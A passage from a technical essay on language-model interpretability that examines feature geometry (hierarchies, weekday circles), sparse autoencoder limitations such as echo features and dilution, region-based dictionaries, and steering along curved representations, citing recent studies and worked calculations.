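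Their first reason is that in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random vectors is typically only about 0.02, and a random point almost never lies inside the polytope formed by a few others. Their second is that whitening, the change of coordinates, pushes word vectors towards right angles with each other. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors orthogonal, and the predicted relation would hold for any made-up hierarchy.

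Take three orthogonal word vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ of length 1. Call all three words "bleggs" and the first one a "lant", and represent each group by its average. Then

$$\tfrac{a+b+c}{3}\cdot\Big(a - \tfrac{a+b+c}{3}\Big) = \tfrac13 - \tfrac39 = 0 ,$$

just as for birds and animals. (Golechha and colleagues use sums for the groups, and the result is then −2, but averages repair the argument.) All that matters is that one set of words contains the other.

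Park or one of his co-authors pointed out in a comment on the first post that the plot for joy and sadness had not used an estimated vector for joy. With one, the cosine similarity between sadness and sadness minus joy was 0.68, far from the zero of a right angle. The commenter also conceded that the original experiments lacked baselines and described new ones. When a randomly chosen parent replaced the real one, the cosine between the parent and the child minus the parent was no longer near zero.

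That baseline is easy to beat. If $c$ and $p$ are unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between $p$ and $c - p$ is about −0.71 because $c - p$ contains $-p$. Lee, Canby and colleagues also call the contrast largely trivial.

In the second, better baseline, Park and colleagues shuffled the word vectors, so the sets of words stayed the same but the vectors no longer matched the words' meanings. The right angles remained, which confirms that nested sets produce them. They then fitted parent and child to separate random samples, each with 70% of its group's words, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's words. The cosine stayed near 0 for the real vectors but moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones, roughly what the missing overlap alone would produce. For unrelated word vectors and a child with half the parent's words, the calculation with averages gives −0.24.

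The real vectors in a category therefore share a component that the shuffled ones lack, which is why different samples of animal words have similar averages. This is evidence that the categories are real, but only weak evidence for the right angles. If a parent's vector is the average of its words, the differences between its children and the parent, weighted by the number of words, add up to zero. Their weighted average dot product with the parent is then zero too, whatever the model has learned. The theory is informative only if each child's difference from the parent is separately at a right angle to the parent. The objectors welcomed the new controls but still worried about steering, since one would expect a vector for joy to reduce sadness.

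A hierarchy could also come from simple word statistics. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words close together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often, and that this tendency falls roughly exponentially with their distance $d$ in the hierarchy. For a small tree of organisms, the fitted strength of the tendency is $1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$. Birds and fish are two steps apart, as are flowers and trees, while an animal and a plant are four steps apart. For these four words alone, the resulting embeddings give the contrast between animals and plants a weight of 2.11 and the contrast between birds and fish a weight of 1.80. The broadest division therefore lies along the strongest axis, and finer divisions lie along weaker ones.

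Nava and Wyart proved this order for regular trees and confirmed it in word2vec, a much simpler model than a transformer, and in Gemma's output vectors. They conclude that the hierarchical geometry is real but needs no mechanism specific to hierarchies. Related work derives circles for the months from similar statistics. We should therefore expect text to produce sensible shapes in the activations, and only interventions like those on the weekday circle can show that a model uses them.

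### Does a curve refute the hypothesis?

Lee, Canby and colleagues describe circles, spirals and the onion code as inherently nonlinear representations, and count them as counterexamples to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. The day of the week, for example, doesn't have a single direction, though the strong version requires one for every feature.

Engels and colleagues take a more moderate view. An earlier version of their paper had the title "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear", which started a debate, and they then added "One-Dimensionally". They agree that the circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a plane, and nonlinear only in the sense that a plane is not a line. Their revised hypothesis keeps the sum and lets each term have several dimensions:

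$$h = \sum_i V_i f_i ,$$

where $f_i$ is a short list of numbers, such as the cosine and sine of the day, and the matrix $V_i$ places it in activation space. On this view, the central idea survives. Features still add up, different features still occupy nearly orthogonal spaces, and linear probes still read the coordinates. The revision is even stricter in one respect, because it requires the terms to be irreducible, whereas the original would accept any way of cutting the plane into two directions.

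The best reply is that any seven points fit into six dimensions, so a claim that the days of the week lie in some linear subspace excludes nothing unless it also limits the number of dimensions. The original hypothesis was useful because it implied that one vector would both identify a feature and change it. For "two days later", the difference of means is zero, and the vector that moves Monday to Wednesday does not move Friday to Sunday. A researcher who relied on the hypothesis to justify these tools would be wrong about weekdays, even though the circle of days lies in a plane.

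Both sides agree about the geometry, so the dispute is mostly over which claim should be called the linear representation hypothesis. The circle refutes the version that assigns one direction to each feature, which most probing and steering relies on. It doesn't refute the version that allows multi-dimensional features. The onion code is a more serious threat to that version, because even a complete list of linear readings can miss information the network stores this way. So far the evidence for the onion code comes from recurrent networks, while the evidence for circles, helices and spheres comes from transformers.

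## What the missing structure costs sparse autoencoders and steering

Researchers look for features with sparse autoencoders and change a model's behaviour with steering vectors. Both methods usually treat an activation as an unstructured set of directions. If the activation has more structure, an autoencoder can split one concept into many dictionary entries, and a steering vector can produce activations unlike any the model computes from text.

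### What the autoencoder's loss rewards

A sparse autoencoder converts an activation $h$ into a list of strengths $f$, then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d .$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is one direction in the dictionary and has length 1. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L = |h - \hat h|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

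The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength, which keeps most directions inactive. Some versions limit the number of active directions instead.

The assumption that directions are independent comes from the second term of the loss. For a fixed dictionary, minimising the loss gives the most probable strengths if each strength is statistically independent of the others and the errors are random noise. The loss has no term for pairs of directions, so "Monday" is no more closely linked to "Tuesday" than to "refusal".

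### Two directions for every concept

Wattenberg and Viégas show what this could mean for a model that uses matrix binding. Let $z = x + Ay$, where $x$ and $y$ describe two items and $A$ is a random rotation. Both items draw on the same $m$ feature directions $v_i$, and each feature is present in each item with probability $1/m$. Then

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^m a_i v_i + \sum_{i=1}^m b_i\,(A v_i),$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are 1 if feature $i$ is present in the first or second item and 0 otherwise. In a space with many dimensions, the rotated directions are nearly orthogonal to the originals. The sum therefore looks just like a sparse sum of $2m$ unrelated features, and a good autoencoder should find all $2m$. The dictionary would have one entry for a duck in first place and another for a duck in second place. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. A list of three items would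 give three entries per concept.

A compressed outer product could be worse, with up to $m^2$ directions, one for each combination. Many combinations would be too rare for a sparse autoencoder to find, even if their parts are common. For example, its dictionary may include "inspiring" and "architecture" but not "inspiring architecture".

Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for one linear map that pairs up many apparent duplicates. This test needs held-out pairs, because in 512 dimensions a matrix can map any 512 independent directions to any other 512.

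They describe their arguments as conjectural. The derivation follows from its assumptions, but whether transformers meet those assumptions is an empirical question. In word-list experiments, McCoy and colleagues predicted the direction for a word in a new position from its directions in other positions. This offers some support, because we would expect that regularity among echoes, but it doesn't show that an autoencoder splits words in this way.

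### Why the best predictor may steer badly

Echo features could also explain why the best vector for predicting a behaviour sometimes differs from the best one for changing it. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, a layer adds information about the previous token to each token:

$$t_i' = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}.$$

If $v$ was the direction for toxic content before this layer, then after the layer $v$ marks a toxic current word and $Av$ marks a toxic previous word. Suppose a researcher fits a probe at the last word of each prompt to predict whether the model will write something toxic. If that word is always harmless, such as "the", $v$ is never active there, and the probe's direction will be $Av$.

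Now suppose later layers compute the toxicity of the next word as $0.9c + 0.1p$, where $c$ is the strength of $v$ and $p$ the strength of $Av$. (These weights are invented, but Wattenberg and Viégas also think the current word could matter more.) Take a token where both words are toxic, and subtract a vector of length 1:

| Vector subtracted | $c$ | $p$ | Toxicity of the next word |
|---|---|---|---|
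| None | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| $Av$, the probe's direction | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| $v$ | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| The best mixture of the two | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.09 |

The best steering vector is 84 degrees from the probe's direction, even though the probe was perfect on its training tokens. An autoencoder would list both toxicity directions, but a researcher would still need experiments to find the right mixture of them.

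Researchers have observed such gaps, for instance with sentiment and truth. But a gap alone is poor evidence for echoes, because a probe can also pick up correlated features, and probe weights and added vectors respond differently to a change of coordinates.

### Relations without a direction

Wattenberg and Viégas's other worry is that a dictionary may miss some information altogether. One example is the binding ID, the matching label on tokens that belong together. Feng and Steinhardt found a matrix $A_{\text{id}}$ that extracts these labels, so that two tokens are bound when

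$$A_{\text{id}}\,t_1 \approx A_{\text{id}}\,t_2 .$$

The label for the spy and the red box could be $(0.8, 0.6)$ in one text and $(-0.6, 0.8)$ in the next. If labels point in all directions equally often, their average over many texts is zero, so a difference of means would not reveal a direction for them. An autoencoder would also have no recurring directions to learn and would need many directions to reconstruct the labels.

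Wattenberg and Viégas propose training autoencoders on differences between tokens' activations to find relations between the tokens. The label cancels out of the difference if the tokens belong together and remains if they don't. Experiments support the existence of the labels, but their randomness and the effect on dictionaries are conjecture.

### Many directions for one curve

Researchers have measured what autoencoders do to curved features, and a circle shows why the loss favours splitting them. Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1 around zero. Four directions at right angles, two of them opposite the other two, can rebuild every point exactly. The point at 30 degrees has strengths of 0.87 and 0.5 on the two nearest directions, so its penalty is $1.37\lambda$. With $n$ evenly spaced directions and the best possible strengths, the average penalty is

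$$\lambda\,\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}.$$

| Directions on the circle | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average penalty | $1.27\lambda$ | $1.05\lambda$ | $1.01\lambda$ | $1.003\lambda$ |

Reconstruction is perfect in every case, so the loss differs only in the penalty, which keeps falling as the split gets finer, though soon by tiny amounts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports the same pattern in autoencoders trained on a circle, where covering the circle with more directions lowered the loss slightly. In a dictionary of limited size, those extra directions may take the place of rarer features.

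*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of directions spans the whole curve and is active for every value. In shattering, different directions cover different stretches of the curve. In dilution, many overlapping directions are active and no small group is enough.

In the first experiment, autoencoders trained on artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes captured the shapes best when about four directions could be active at once, and did worse with fewer or more. But a researcher has to choose that number before knowing which shapes a model contains.

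They then trained five types of autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variation in the activations. For each curved feature, they added dictionary directions one at a time, choosing the most useful remaining one at each step. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of directions exceeded the number of dimensions the feature occupies, which is dilution. In the feature for calendar years, some directions were active for years ending in a particular digit, and others for years in a particular decade.

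The standard for capture is slightly too strict. Strengths cannot be negative, so a circle around zero needs at least three directions even though it lies in two dimensions. One extra direction would therefore mean little, but the excess in Llama was much larger.

Bassi and Tomar looked for the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using existing autoencoders. They called a direction selective if its activity at the value where it was most active was more than three times its average activity. For bracket depth, 15 of the 20 most informative directions were selective in one layer of the smaller model. For a number's order of magnitude, up to 12 of 20 were selective, but none rose or fell steadily with the value. Bassi and Tomar count this as a failure to find an orderly family of directions. The directions' erratic activity is better evidence for that view than the lack of a steady rise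 or fall, because directions that each cover one stretch of a curve should rise and then fall.

### Groups and regions instead of single directions

One remedy is to change the dictionary. A Matryoshka autoencoder has nested dictionaries, and the smallest must reconstruct the activation by itself, so broad features tend to come before details. Matching pursuit picks the direction that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution and repeats on what remains, so each choice depends on earlier ones. Both can produce a hierarchy, but neither records the order of the days of the week around a circle. Bhalla and colleagues tested five types of autoencoder, including Matryoshka. Their averaged results show dilution but don't show whether nesting helped.

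Another option is to keep the dictionary and work out afterwards which directions belong together. Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, borrowed from physics. Let $s_i$ be 1 if direction $i$ is active and −1 if not. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i c_i s_i\Big).$$

The numbers $c_i$ account for how often each direction is active, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two directions, controlling for the others. Links are positive between directions that jointly span a curve and negative between directions for separate stretches of it, which are rarely active together. A strong link of either sign therefore suggests that two directions belong to the same feature.

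One test used the three best directions each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links separated the three groups clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often one direction is active when another is, but cosine similarity between the directions did not. Engels and colleagues had grouped directions by similarity, which may be why they found so few interpretable groups in GPT-2. When applied to a whole dictionary, the Ising method also found an unexpected group of directions for measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

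The test was small, with only nine directions, and Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround. It identifies a group but not the order of its members or the shape they form. To find these, a researcher still has to project the activations onto the group and inspect the result.

A third approach replaces the dictionary with a map of regions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a mixture of factor analysers, which describes an activation as

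$$h = \mu_k + W_k u + \varepsilon .$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$, the columns of $W_k$ are a few directions that apply only within that region, $u$ is the position along them, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Training adjusts all the regions together to make the observed activations as probable as possible under

$$p(h) = \sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal N\big(h;\ \mu_k,\ W_kW_k^\top + \Psi\big),$$

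where $\pi_k$ is the share of activations in region $k$, $\mathcal N$ is a normal distribution and $\Psi$ is the variance of the noise. They fitted between 1,000 and 32,000 regions, with ten local directions each, to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. One region in Llama is centred on the word "National", and its local directions separate sports leagues, historic registers and political bodies.

The comparison of methods tested whether changing selected components changed one specific thing, such as the continent a model gives for an entity or the option it picks in a multiple-choice question. In the table, DAS is a leading method that uses labels to search for the right subspace.

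| Test (accuracy, %) | PCA | Autoencoder | Regions | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Country, Gemma | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Language, Llama | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The regions beat the autoencoders in every comparison, but plain PCA did better than both on Llama's multiple-choice test. The local directions matter for some features. With region centres alone, Gemma's score stayed at 86% for continents but fell from 80% to 39% for multiple choice.

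Moving activations towards a region's centre also steered better than adding an autoencoder's direction in most settings. It roughly doubled the median score on Gemma and raised it by about a third on Llama, except at one layer. Shafran and colleagues report that 96% of a typical region-based description was interpretable, compared with 29% for autoencoders. This comparison is less convincing because they judged the autoencoder's directions by written descriptions, but the local positions by whether neighbouring examples shared a theme.

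The map of regions leaves out structure too. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, so one concept often spreads over several regions, and the model does not record which regions belong together. The individual local directions are also arbitrary, because rotating them within their subspace leaves the probabilities unchanged. Independent features can multiply the number of regions needed. If an activation held both a weekday and a month, covering every combination would take 7 × 12 = 84 regions, compared with 7 + 12 = 19 to cover each value separately. *Through the LENS* (2026) extends the method to models that process images as well as text.

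### Steering along a curve

A straight steering path between two points on a curve leaves the curve. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tested the consequences in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model long lists of random whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. As they raised the mean from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations traced a curve.

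Adding half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700 moved the model's predictions from a mean of 300 to one of 500, but made them much too spread out. Moving along a curve fitted through the intermediate averages instead kept the spread close to 100.

The fitted curve had an advantage because it used examples with a mean of 500. A straight step from the average for 300 to the average for 500 would also have ended on the curve. The experiment is therefore evidence against using one long vector for every value in between, and weaker evidence against straight steps in general.

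Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two paths for weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. With $h_0$ and $h_1$ as the starting and final activations, the paths are

$$h_{\text{line}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad h_{\text{curve}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big),$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 1 and $s(u)$ is the point on the fitted curve at position $u$. If Monday is at position 0 and Thursday at 3, the halfway point on the curve is at 1.5, between Tuesday and Wednesday.

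The model's most likely answer moved through the days in order along the curved path, but along the straight path probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. A perfect flat circle would not obviously cause these jumps. The straight midpoint between Monday and Thursday on such a circle is $(0.05, 0.22)$, which is close to the centre but still lies in the direction midway between Tuesday and Wednesday. If each day had its own direction at right angles to the others, the midpoint would score 0.5 for Monday and Thursday and 0 for every other day. Llama's behaviour looks more like the case with separate directions, so its curve probably bends through more than two dimensions.

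They also measured how far the model's answers strayed from its answers without intervention. The distance between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ was $-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}$, which is 0 if they are identical. For weekdays, the total distance along the path was 0.34 for the curve and 0.93 for the line. For ages, the totals were 5.21 and 13.49. On average, the line's total was 2.8 times the curve's. If 5.21 is read as an average over the path, it would mean an overlap of only about 0.5%, so even the curve may produce unnatural answers for ages.

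The smooth order is partly built into the method, because the fitted curve passes through the average for each day in calendar order. Wurgaft and colleagues got better evidence from a reverse experiment, in which they chose a natural sequence of answers and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the values were 0.47 and 0.24.

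Both paths end at the same activation, so following the curve doesn't help if the only goal is to make the model answer "Thursday". The curve matters for intermediate values and gradual changes.

### Categories with many members

Steering a model towards "animals" should produce more than one kind of animal. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods that each describe a concept as a set of points in activation space. They tested the methods on animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years in four models. They drew points from each set, moved the model's activation towards each point, and had another language model judge the resulting text. The score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of four ratings: whether the concept appears, fluency, how well the text follows the instruction, and variety.

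The most successful general description was a centre plus a few directions,

$$\{\,b + Lq \,\},$$

where $b$ is the average activation for the concept, the columns of $L$ are the directions and $q$ can be any list of coefficients.

| Method | All concepts, Gemma-3-1B | Days, Gemma-3-27B | Days, Llama-3.1-8B | Days, Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| One direction (difference of means) | 1.04 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
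| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 1.40 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| Centre plus differences between members' means | 1.59 | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| Curve | Not applicable | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |

Most of the gain came from the centre. On Gemma-3-1B, random points around it scored 1.39 without any learned directions, though this worked much less well on the other models. Appapogu and colleagues call the curve the best method overall for days, but their table only partly supports this. Prompting beat the curve on Llama and Qwen, and all five methods that used a centre and directions also beat it on Llama. The curve also requires ordered values, so it can't describe animals.

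The comparison may underrate single directions. According to the paper, the coefficients come from a normal distribution around zero. A single direction has no centre to add, so about half of the samples would point away from the concept. Adding a fixed positive multiple of the direction avoids this, but Appapogu and colleagues found that it often made the model repeat a few members of the category. So a single direction seems poor at producing variety, though perhaps not as poor as the scores suggest.

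### When one direction is enough

A single direction requires few assumptions and little data. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters, while a map of 8,000 regions with ten local directions each has about 360 million. A researcher can test the probe on held-out examples and test the direction with one intervention, without guessing the right roles, shape or number of regions.

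The evidence supports linear probes well for detecting a yes-or-no property, provided the test data rule out obvious shortcuts. Linear probes can work even when the representation is curved. In Llama-3.2-1B, Sarfati and colleagues used one linear probe direction for each of nine means to identify which mean the model had inferred, and the probes were 87 to 99% accurate, depending on the layer. But a probe fitted to two neighbouring means transferred poorly to distant ones, so one direction would not have been enough for the whole range.

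A single direction can control some yes-or-no behaviours, and refusal is the best example. Shafran and colleagues found that a single direction trained with labels, using a method called ReFT-r1, steered better than either autoencoders or regions. Autoencoder directions must therefore steer weakly at least partly because of how they are found. ReFT-r1 scored only 0.68 on MAxBench with Gemma-3-1B, but that test also rewards variety, which a yes-or-no behaviour doesn't need. Prompting also steered better than autoencoders and regions in Shafran and colleagues' tests, and no method consistently beat prompting on MAxBench, so a prompt is a reasonable first thing to try for someone who only wants to change a model's output.

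For a feature with several values, it is often enough to use a separate vector for each change, such as the step from the average for Monday to the average for Thursday. A single vector shared across starting values, such as one for "two days later", is much riskier. Researchers can easily check a shared vector by fitting it on some starting values, testing it on others and looking at the output at half strength.
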